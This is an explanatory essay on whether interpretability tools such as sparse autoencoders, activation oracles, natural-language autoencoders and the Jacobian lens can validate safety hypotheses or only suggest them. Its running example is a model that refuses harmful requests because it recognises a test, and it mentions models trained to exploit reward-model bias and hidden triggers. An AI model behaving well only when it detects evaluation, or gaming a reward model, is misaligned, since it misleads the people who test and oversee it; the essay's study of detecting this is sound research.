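# Whether interpretability tools can validate safety hypotheses or only generate them

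## What it means to suggest a hypothesis about a model and to validate it

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model, whereas most testing looks only at the model's outputs. Its tools turn the numbers a model computes into something people can read, often a short sentence such as "the model suspects that this is a test". Companies and outside auditors would like to base safety decisions on such sentences. Many researchers think the tools are good for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour but too unreliable to determine which explanation is true. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what counts as validating an explanation, because people use "validate" to mean at least five different things.

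A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, continues text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The computation goes through a fixed sequence of steps called layers, often several dozen of them. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token in the text. The list is commonly thousands of entries long. Any information from the prompt that the model uses in its answer has to pass through the activations, so interpretability researchers study them.

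The numbers inside a model have no labels showing what they represent. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. A single number in an activation also tends to respond to several kinds of thing.

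Asking a model for its reasons is not enough to validate a hypothesis about how it reached an answer. The reply is more text from the same next-token process, and nothing in that process guarantees that the stated reason matches the computation behind the earlier answer. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, imagines a family doctor who doubts an AI system's diagnosis and asks "Why do you think that?" The doctor may get a rationalisation made up after the fact, or the same conclusion in different words. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in text before the answer. Sharkey and colleagues cite five studies which found that chains of thought do not entirely match the process that led to the decision. A written reason may still be true, but a reader cannot tell from the text alone.

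### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science have long distinguished having an idea from showing that it holds up. In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) called these the context of discovery and the context of justification. He observed that real thinking is vague, jumps around and skips steps, and he left its study to psychology. The theory of knowledge deals with what he called a rational reconstruction, the orderly chain of reasoning that would justify the result. A mathematician, for example, may arrive at a theorem by one line of thought and publish a proof that follows another.

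Popper (1959), in *The Problem of Induction*, separated proposing a hypothesis from testing it more sharply. How someone arrives at an idea has no bearing on whether it is true, and testing can start only once somebody has stated the idea. The tester then deduces predictions from it and compares them with experimental results. A failed prediction refutes the theory, while a successful one supports it for the time being. Popper called a theory that withstands severe tests "corroborated", but he held that corroboration never shows a theory to be true or even probable.

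On this view, an interpretability tool can suggest a hypothesis, as a flash of insight does. The tool's reliability hardly matters here, just as it hardly matters whether a chemist got an idea from a dream, because only the later test can validate the hypothesis.

Several philosophers have objected that the contexts of discovery and justification overlap, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* sets out their arguments. Norwood Hanson held that proposing a hypothesis already involves reasoning, because if a certain type of hypothesis would make a surprising fact unsurprising, there is good reason to develop a hypothesis of that type. Critics replied that this reasoning supports too many hypotheses, since many would explain the same fact. Other philosophers described a stage of preliminary appraisal, which gives reasons to take a hypothesis seriously before there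 are reasons to accept it. Thomas Nickles went further and counted deriving a claim from established results as a justification in its own right.

The objections are partly right. A tool computes its sentence from the model's own activations, and if the tool has often been right before, the sentence is some evidence even before anyone tests it further. That may be enough evidence to justify a week of an auditor's time but far too little to justify releasing a model.

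### The field's own account of validation

Sharkey and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe how the field reverse-engineers a network. Researchers break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and then validate the descriptions. A description is only a hypothesis until it is validated, and they write in their review that interpretability researchers have commonly confused hypotheses with conclusions.

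They argue that a faithful explanation is hard to tell apart from a merely plausible one, and cite an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an early language model. People looked at the texts that most strongly activated a given direction in the model's activations (a fixed pattern across the model's internal numbers) and wrote down what the direction meant. The meanings they gave for the same direction differed dramatically depending on which dataset the texts came from.

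Sharkey and colleagues judge a hypothesis by whether it makes good predictions about the network's behaviour. Researchers can use it to predict how strongly a component will respond to new inputs or what will happen if the component is switched off. They can also use it to explain the network's odd failures, or to build an input that should make it fail. Researchers have also replaced part of a network with a handmade substitute based on the explanation, and tested their tools on small networks whose workings they knew because people had set the weights by hand. The most demanding check on the list is whether researchers can use the explanation to achieve a practical goal better than they could with competing methods.

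The review adds that many researchers check a hypothesis by applying a second method of description, and that a different result invalidates the hypothesis. That seems too strong, because the second method may be the one that is wrong. A bigger problem is that the checks establish different things. Predicting when a component will be active doesn't show that it has any effect, and a model that has been edited successfully may still contain a danger elsewhere.

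### A refusal with three claims behind it

A safety hypothesis is a claim about a model's internals that is relevant to risk. In an invented example, evaluators testing a model before its release ask it how to make a nerve agent, and it refuses. An interpretability tool applied to the activations for that request returns the words "this looks like a safety evaluation", and somebody writes in the test report that *the model refused the harmful request because it recognised a test*. If this is right, the refusal is weak evidence of what the model would do for a real customer. Auditors of real models do encounter versions of this case. "Recognised" here means only that the activations carry the information that the situation is a test, without implying anything about awareness.

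The sentence makes three claims:

- *Representation.* While the model processed the request, its activations carried the information that this was probably a test.
- *Cause.* That information made a difference. Without it, and with everything else unchanged, the model would have complied, or would have refused less often.
- *Behaviour outside tests.* The model would respond differently to the same request from a real user.

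Finding that a brain or a model represents a property does not show that the representation causes behaviour. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give examples from both in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Neuroscientists can read off the category of an object that a person is looking at from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. In language models, how accurately a classifier reads a property off the activations may not reflect how much the property matters to behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, urge similar care in interpreting studies from 2016 to 2019 that catalogued the information present in models' activations.

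In the nerve-agent case, the activations might represent both "this is a test" and "this would kill people", and the model might refuse only because of the second. It would then be true that the model represents being tested, but false that this representation caused the refusal. Either representation might also be enough on its own to cause the refusal, in which case the model would still refuse after the one about tests was deleted.

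The causal claim and the claim about behaviour outside tests can also each be true without the other. A real user's request for a nerve agent may look like a test to the model, which would then refuse it for the same bad reason it refuses in tests. Or the model may comply with real users because their requests come at the end of long conversations, in which its refusals weaken. Its behaviour would then differ outside tests, but not because it recognises tests.

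### Five things "validate" can mean

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) describes a translation model that translates "the doctor" into the Spanish masculine form. One neuron controls this choice. In the toy training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the neuron might represent either "doctor" or "male". The model would be biased only if it represents "doctor". More data of this kind can't distinguish the two hypotheses, so someone has to test the model on a sentence about a doctor who is a woman.

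Safety tests set the same trap, because evaluators' prompts tend to be harmful and artificial together. A tool that reports test recognition may be responding to the harm. To find out, researchers need prompts on which the two readings predict different outputs:

| Prompt | Output if the tool tracks tests | Output if the tool tracks harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful request, obvious test | "test" | "test" |
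| Harmful request, ordinary setting | nothing | "test" |
| Harmless request, obvious test | "test" | nothing |
| Harmless request, ordinary setting | nothing | nothing |

Only the middle two rows separate the readings, and the original observation belongs to the top row. Testing other explanations, such as that the tool tracks stilted wording or fiction, would require more rows. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) grades the experiments that AI agents propose by a similar standard. A plan earns the top mark if it cleanly separates the hypothesis from nearby alternatives, and the middle mark if it leaves important alternatives open or bundles several claims together. An experiment that tested the refusal sentence as a whole would earn the middle mark at best, because the sentence makes three claims.

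To show that something causes a model's behaviour, researchers have to change it and watch what the model does. They can intervene on the activations or make a counterfactual edit to the prompt. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate interventions with the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". Researchers copy an activation from the Italian prompt into the model's run on the French one and see whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. If it does, the activation carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. Researchers can't learn from this experiment about what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

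To check whether a model refuses a request because it recognizes a test, researchers would write the request twice, with and without the signs of a test, and swap activations between the two runs. If the hypothesis is right, refusals should become rarer when the swap removes the information about the test, and other changes of the same size should not affect how often the model refuses. The two versions must also be alike in every other way that matters, which is hard to achieve in natural language.

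A high score for faithfulness or completeness does not by itself validate a causal hypothesis, because a description can agree with the model and still identify something that only correlates with the cause. *Position* (2026), an audit of causal claims in interpretability papers, criticizes the use of such scores to support causal claims without stating the assumptions those claims need.

Interventions can make a component seem less or more important than it is. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers disable one component of a language model, later components partly make up for the loss, so the disabled component may have contributed to a refusal even if the model still refuses without it. An intervention can also exaggerate a component's role. Temporarily silencing a song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts the song at once, while permanent damage to the region causes only a passing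 deficit, because the sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits.

A second line of evidence adds support to the extent that its errors have different origins from those of the first. A second tool trained on the same examples may repeat the first tool's mistake. Better evidence on the refusal would be the model's behaviour when evaluators disguise the test, or training records showing that it saw thousands of documents about safety evaluations. Such evidence does not have to prove a cause, but it must be evidence that would probably have come out differently if the hypothesis were false.

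Suppose now that the tool had returned nothing about tests, and the evaluators wanted to conclude that the refusal was sincere. They would need to know how often the tool misses information that is present, which means trying it on cases where they know from another source that the information is there. Even then, they would have evidence about only one prompt. "This model never behaves well merely because it recognises a test" is a universal claim, and testing more prompts cannot prove it, just as, in Popper's example, no number of white swans shows that all swans are white. Evaluators can at best put a bound on how often the model behaves well for that reason on prompts like those they tried.

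**Raising reliable alarms in use.** A monitor runs on a working model and flags cases for somebody to act on. In the example, it might flag every refusal that came with signs of test recognition, so that evaluators discount it. If 50 of 1,000 refusals are really due to test recognition, a monitor that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest raises 140 alarms, of which 45 are correct. Whether that is good enough depends on how the harm of discarding a genuine refusal compares with the harm of trusting a misleading one. Validating the monitor requires counting its hits and false alarms, at a threshold fixed beforehand, on the kind of material it will process in use. A monitor can pass this test without anyone knowing why it works, and even a flawless causal experiment on one prompt is not enough to produce a reliable monitor.

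### Why a tool's output cannot test the hypothesis it suggested

Validating a hypothesis about a model requires evidence beyond what suggested it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes the error of using the same data for both, called circular analysis or "double dipping". In one example, researchers measure how fast a group of neurons fires before and after a treatment and find no overall change. They then sort the neurons by their activity before the treatment and find a significant effect. The sorting alone can produce this effect, because a neuron that happened to be quiet at the first measurement will tend to be more active at the second. An auditor makes the same mistake by searching ten thousand internal signals for the one that best separates refusals from compliance, then citing how well it separates the same prompts as evidence.

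Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, gives the general form. A procedure uses data to construct a hypothesis that fits them, and then uses the same data again as evidence for it. Bayes' rule puts a figure on the error:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{output if the hypothesis is true})}{P(\text{output if it is false})}$$

Suppose the odds that the model represented a test were 1 to 9, a probability of 10 per cent, and that the tool returns its sentence three times as often when the claim is true as when it is false. The sentence raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. If the auditor then cites the sentence as confirmation of the idea it suggested, the auditor counts the same evidence twice and raises the odds to 9 to 9, or 50 per cent.

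Fresh data do not always validate a hypothesis that an interpretability tool suggested. If the tool labels every harmful request a test, it will label twenty new harmful requests the same way, and those results add almost no evidence. Reusing the data that suggested a hypothesis is not always a fault, either. Mayo (2020) concludes that novelty, in any of the senses philosophers have proposed, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good test. She instead requires a severe test, one that would probably have exposed the hypothesis as false if it were false. A thermometer reading of 21 degrees both suggests that the room is at 21 degrees and supports that hypothesis well, because people have checked thermometers against temperatures they knew by other means. An interpretability tool could become similarly reliable evidence if it gave correct results on models whose internals somebody already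 knows.

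## How the tools turn a model's activations into candidate explanations

How far to trust an interpretability tool's output depends partly on what the tool was trained to optimise. Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens all take in activations and return words. Their designers couldn't train them on a large collection of true statements about models' reasoning, because no such collection exists, so they optimised something easier to measure and hoped the words would be informative.

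### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train alongside a finished language model. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a longer list of numbers, $z$, most of which are zero. Each entry in $z$ is the strength of one feature, and each feature has its own direction in the model's activations. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to get a rebuilt activation, $\hat{h}$. Barez and colleagues give the standard quantity that training tries to minimise, averaged over many activations:

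$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1\right]$$

The squared term measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. The term with $\lambda$ adds up the sizes of the feature strengths, which penalizes using many features at once. Training proceeds by slight changes, so it uses this sum rather than a count of active features, which would express the aim more directly but does not change when a strength changes slightly. The sum can also be lowered without using fewer features. An SAE could shrink a strength from 5 to 0.05, make that feature's direction 100 times as long, and rebuild the same activation with a hundredth of the penalty. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of every direction at 1.

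The design assumes that an activation is roughly the sum of a few directions from a large set, and that each direction corresponds to a concept. Barez and colleagues consider this a useful approximation that holds in some settings but not others.

After training, a feature is only a position in a list, and a separate step gives it a label. A person or a language model looks at the snippets of text on which the feature was most active and writes down what they have in common. Someone can then check the label against examples. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) includes a prompt for this check. It contains the proposed label and a set of snippets, with the words on which the feature was active marked, and the judge answers yes or no for each snippet.

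Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe how researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied Claude Haiku 3.5's answer to a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found a feature labelled "Texas" that became active before the model answered "Austin". They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates part of the model's computation and whose features get their labels in the same way. The tool's output is the word "Texas" and a number for how strongly the feature was active.

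Successful training shows that a few features are enough to rebuild the activation approximately, but not that people can make sense of those features. The label is tested separately, by how well it predicts where the feature is active in new text. Šekrst and Geld point out that the OpenAI researchers who first automated the labelling, in 2023, acknowledged a weakness in this test. A label that describes what a feature does and a label that describes something correlated with it can score equally well, and the second may fail when the data change. The labels "safety test" and "harmful request" in the nerve-agent case could be such a pair.

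A further problem is that a transcoder can match a model's outputs through a mechanism that the model doesn't use. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, which can put the same list in order by different steps.

### Activation oracles

With an SAE, an auditor gets whatever features happen to be active. With an activation oracle, the auditor can ask a question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study and train it further to answer questions about activations. The procedure has four steps:

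1. Run the original model on a prompt and save one or more of its activations.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle with the layer number, one placeholder token for each saved activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. While the oracle processes this prompt, add each saved activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the oracle continue the text, and read the continuation as its answer.

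Saved activations vary in length (the size of the list of numbers taken as a whole), so the third step rescales them. If $h_i$ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder $i$ and $v_i$ is the saved one, the oracle carries on with

$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

which gives the added part the same length as the oracle's own activation.

Researchers train the oracle on about a million examples with known answers, from three kinds of task. In one, the oracle answers questions about the instructions a model was given, for example about the assistant's tone. In another, it answers yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. In the third, it predicts up to 20 tokens of the text just before or after the point the activations came from. This last task needs no human answers, so researchers can produce examples from any text.

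For a demonstration, Karvonen and colleagues used a model trained to play the word game Taboo. The model gives hints about a secret word, here "tree", but never says it. They saved activations from a conversation that did not contain the word and asked the oracle about them. Its answers gave both the model's goal and the word. Auditors can ask about test recognition in the same way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses the question "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" and compares the probability the oracle assigns to each word. It puts the two options in both orders, in case the oracle is biased towards whichever comes last. One version of the question restricts the next word to these two options, so the oracle has to pick one even if the activation contains nothing about either.

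Training makes the oracle good at questions whose answers researchers could look up in a text, but it doesn't guarantee correct answers to questions about what a model believes. Even a correct answer could have come about in several ways. The activation may have carried the model's own assessment that it was in a test, or it may have carried enough of the prompt for the oracle to reconstruct the prompt and infer from it that the model was in a test. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, call the second case text inversion and say that it makes oracles hard to evaluate. They also list made-up answers and vagueness among the important problems of current oracles. Their improved training made the oracles noticeably more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

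The question itself can also supply the answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) asks each oracle "What is the secret word in this text?", and most replies are a fixed sentence with a word filled in. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles with a simpler recipe and found that rewording a question could shift scores by 10 per cent in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a request to bypass electronic locks, it gave an unrelated reply, that users choose the name "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable. They found such inventions harder to spot in an oracle's answer than in an unprompted description, because an oracle can build a plausible story around the question.

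### Natural-language autoencoders

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) needs neither a question nor a fixed list of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed the method on Claude models, and a researcher named Chalnev independently arrived at a close relative of it. Two models work as a pair, both starting as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a text $z$ of a few short paragraphs. The *reconstructor* receives only the text and computes an activation from it. Training tries to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original:

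$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary error correction. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several texts for the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write texts like those that led to the smallest errors.

If the original and rebuilt activations both have length 1, their squared error is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The reward is the negative of this error. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives its value as 0 for a perfect match, −2 for an unrelated direction and −4 for the opposite direction. Papers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the NLA's error with the error from always guessing the average activation.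 If that guess has an error of 0.5 and the NLA has an error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7.

Nothing in the loss requires readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a *warm start*. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 half-finished texts and asked what a language model reading them "must be 'thinking about'", then trained both halves of the NLA on the replies. A penalty during reinforcement learning keeps the verbalizer's writing close to this style. The FVE was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. The readable style of an NLA's output thus comes from another model's guesses, which they acknowledge introduce unknown biases.

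The paper's introductory example is a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before Claude Opus 4.6 had written anything, the NLA's text repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended the second line with "rabbit". The same text also quoted "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer" as part of the prompt, which contained nothing like it.

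### How a false description can rebuild an activation

An NLA's text can contain both a good clue and an invented quotation because the reconstructor only needs enough information to reconstruct the activation. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description which says that an activation responds to apologetic vocabulary such as "sorry" and reflects the model's decision to break bad news gently. The mention of apologetic vocabulary may be enough for the reconstruction. If so, deleting the claim about the model's decision, or replacing it with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score little or not at all. When a claim about purpose does affect the reconstruction, training rewards it for bringing the result closer to the target, whether or not the claim is true.

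Chalnev's own results fit this argument. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), his tool's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Chalnev took this to show mainly that the round trip worked, "not that the descriptions are good". Simple classifiers trained on the same activations sorted them into categories better than his tool did.

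False statements can even improve the score. One of the texts that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used was about Korean historical records, and the NLA's description wrongly included the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" as a source mentioned in the text. Naming a Korean chronicle probably still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also describes reconstructions that depend on a false phrase.

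*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, shows more drastically that a good reconstruction score is compatible with a description that is nearly all wrong. It compares two NLAs trained on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One had a warm start on Claude's best guesses about each text, and the other on guesses that Claude made deliberately implausible. The NLAs ended up with almost the same FVE, 0.70 and 0.68. Another Claude model judged 7.6 per cent of the normal NLA's claims plausible, down from 21 per cent before reinforcement learning, and 0.7 per cent of the other's. Both NLAs usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and this alone may explain much of their success at reconstruction. The model and the training set were small, so the rates are weak evidence about NLAs for the largest models.

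### What the NLA paper measured

To measure false statements, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions into separate claims and check each against the source text. They report a "substantial" rate of false claims that stayed roughly flat through training. According to the Alignment Forum post, the paper found that 64 per cent of claims about the text's theme were plausible, compared with 28 per cent of claims naming a person or thing and 24 per cent of claims giving a detail such as a quotation. This NLA's reconstruction score (FVE) was only 0.61, lower than those of the small Qwen NLAs that were wrong far more often. Reconstruction scores therefore cannot rank NLAs for different models by truthfulness.

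The paper tested several signs by which a reader might recognise the true claims:

- *Repetition.* The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text. Claims that appeared at several of these positions were more often true than claims that appeared once.
- *Deletion.* They removed one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims did more damage than removing false ones, but the results were noisy, and the paper concludes that the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.
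- *Rewording.* The verbalizer and reconstructor might have developed a private code that a human reader would miss. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which is evidence against such a code.
- *Agreement with SAEs.* SAE features generally supported the descriptions, though features tend to capture broader concepts than the NLA's specific claims.

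The deletion test also supports Šekrst and Geld's criticism. Removing a false claim related to the text hurt the reconstruction more than removing an unrelated false claim. We would expect this if the reconstructor responded to how close a claim is to the text's topic, and true claims helped most because they are usually the closest. Šekrst and Geld add that if training penalized false claims, the rate of false claims should have fallen.

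The researchers also tested whether the descriptions relate to what the model does next. They took the description from the carrot couplet, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" along with the related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at the line break. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". The change worked as intended about half the time, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". In another experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that offered a reward for even numbers, and the model produced odd numbers more often. This result is more informative because the edit did not mention odd numbers. Still, Šekrst and Geld argue that it shows only that the word picks out something that influences the choice.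 That something could be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

The paper's measurements of true and false claims all concern the input text. There is no comparable reference for checking a claim like "the model suspects a test", and the paper says that its results do not carry over to such claims. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, advises looking for recurring themes and corroborating them by independent methods before fully trusting them. The paper also lists other limits. The verbalizer is a full language model and may draw conclusions that go beyond the activation it receives. Each NLA reads a single layer. A model may also hold information that it cannot put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so running it on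 every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce false claims by rewarding accuracy, using Qwen3-8B. When they applied a judge's accuracy reward throughout training, false claims became rarer, but apparently because the descriptions became vaguer. For example, one source text announced an event for students of Korean and mentioned Cornell gift cards. The ordinary NLA's description placed the event at Loyola in Chicago and mentioned a student group from Berkeley, while the description from the NLA trained with the accuracy reward mentioned only an academic event, probably at a university. Adding the reward only for a short final phase of training substantially improved accuracy with little extra vagueness. However, the judge cannot check claims about the model's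 inner state, so its instructions are to neither reward nor penalize them. The reward therefore does not apply directly to the claims that matter most for safety.

More ordinary training isn't a reliable remedy either. Bazzani and Mossing found that all their evaluations improved during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the descriptions became less useful for identifying how the model had solved a maths problem and when a piece of prose was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that training replaces facts useful to an auditor with facts that help the reconstructor more. Copying the input also helps rebuild an activation without telling an auditor anything new, and one variant of the NLA, which received activations from 12 neighbouring tokens, copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary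 NLA.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, as a way to find the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, now or later, without using a second language model. A language model multiplies its last-layer activation by a fixed table of numbers, $W_U$, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, applies the same table to activations from earlier layers. This often produces nonsense, because earlier layers store information in a different format. The J-lens translates the activation into the final layer's format before applying the table.

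To build the translation, Gurnee and colleagues compute what would happen if someone slightly changed one number in the activation at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. The change would affect the final layer at that position and at every later position $t'$. A Jacobian is the table of all these effects, with one entry for each pair of an earlier number and a final number. The J-lens averages it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

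$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read an activation $h_\ell$, researchers multiply it by this averaged table and then apply the model's usual final steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The norm step rescales the result, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The output ranks the whole vocabulary, and people read the top few entries. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", it simply counted to five. The highest-ranked words at the middle layers included "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness". Neither "halfway" nor "done" appeared in the prompt or the answer.

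The J-lens comes from the model's own computation, so there is no describing model that could invent quotations. It ranks words by how strongly activations like this one would tend to promote them, averaged over many contexts. The lens uses an average because the Jacobian for a single prompt would mix the model's general disposition to produce a word with how it was using the concept in that prompt. But averaging also loses information. If a pattern makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and equally less likely in the other half, the effects cancel and the lens shows nothing. The calculation is also exact only for very small changes, but the lens applies it to whole activations. In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the word lists are mostly noise.

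The words the lens returns still need interpreting. In some safety tests it returned "fake" and "fictional", which Gurnee and colleagues take as signs that the model recognised an evaluation. The same words might appear if the model were reading a short story, and the list alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Gurnee and colleagues then changed the activations, which can test an interpretation in ways that reading a list cannot.

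The lens also misses concepts that have no token of their own. It can detect only the directions given by the rows of $W_U J_\ell$, and each row corresponds to one token in the vocabulary. A phrase such as "reward model bias" has no row. In a model that researchers had trained to exploit reward model bias, the lens returned "reward" and "bias" as separate words, and a reader had to guess that they belonged together. If a concept's separate words are too common or too vague to stand out, the reader may see no sign of it. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) presents a method intended to address this by scoring whole phrases. The method forms candidate phrases from the source text and a clue about the first token, computes a direction for each phrase, and compares that direction with the activation.

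### Benchmarks that a tool can pass without the activations

A high benchmark score doesn't show that a tool gets its answers from a model's internals if the input text is enough to answer the questions. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on two methods of describing activations. Patchscopes inserts an activation into an untrained copy of the model. Latent Interpretation Tuning, or LIT, trains the copy to answer questions and is the method on which activation oracles build. The benchmark asks for facts related to something in the text, such as the currency of a country. As a comparison, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question, with no activations at all. The average scores, as fractions of correct answers, were:

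| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIT, from activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, from activations | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary model, from the text alone | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The activations gave no overall advantage. Li and colleagues then trained a model to recover the input text from the activations, and gave the recovered text to an ordinary model along with the question. This did about as well as LIT on most tasks. A describing model could therefore pass the benchmark by recovering the prompt and answering from its own general knowledge. In a further experiment, the describing model contained facts that the model under study lacked. Its answers often reflected its own knowledge, a serious fault in a tool meant to reveal another model's knowledge.

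Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, but the problem may well extend to them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a language model given the full text would probably score highly on all five of their main evaluations, so they use the scores only to compare NLAs with one another. Barez and colleagues cite related evidence from a later study led by Karvonen, in which AI agents had to predict how a model's behaviour would change under altered conditions. Tools that read activations gave the agents no advantage over reading the transcript.

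A fairer benchmark tests for information the model cannot report from the text. Karvonen and colleagues' Taboo models meet this condition, since the secret word never appears in the prompt. Bazzani and Mossing chose naturally occurring cases: the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. They removed documents that gave the answer away and put each question to Qwen3-8B in 32 different wordings. With almost every wording, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its activations than when it read the document itself. This is good evidence that the descriptions can reveal information the model does not give when asked directly. But the benchmark works only for models of roughly Qwen3-8B's ability. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the documents alone, so a high score on the same questions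 would be weak evidence that a tool had read anything from its activations.

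## Why many researchers use the tools to suggest hypotheses

Many interpretability researchers accept that their tools' outputs are often wrong or incomplete but still use them as a source of ideas. They argue that a suggestion can be useful even if it is right only some of the time, and that other methods can test it. If so, an auditor can use a tool to decide what to investigate and rely on other evidence for the conclusion. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, call this a common argument but question whether the tools suggest much that people would not have thought of anyway.

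There is good evidence that NLA outputs, at least, are often wrong, and more training may make this worse. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training went on, NLA descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims, so the trend may depend on the model or on how researchers count errors. Chen also proposes a different training method that rewards a description for narrowing down which activations could fit it. On three families of open models, this method kept the gains in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported details, so error rates may fall as methods improve.

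A description can also identify its activation perfectly but give little help in deciding which description of that activation is true. In an experiment from *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, the true description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat fluent descriptions containing false claims in only 56 to 64 per cent of comparisons.

### Nanda's review of the Jacobian lens

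Neel Nanda leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Anthropic asked him for a public review of its J-lens paper and published it alongside comments by neuroscientists and philosophers in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache et al.). In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) accepts the paper's main scientific claim, that the model keeps intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and agrees that the lens gives useful, if imperfect, access to it. He takes no strong view on whether this memory resembles the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists associate with consciousness, and he is only "somewhat persuaded" that the lens is useful in practice.

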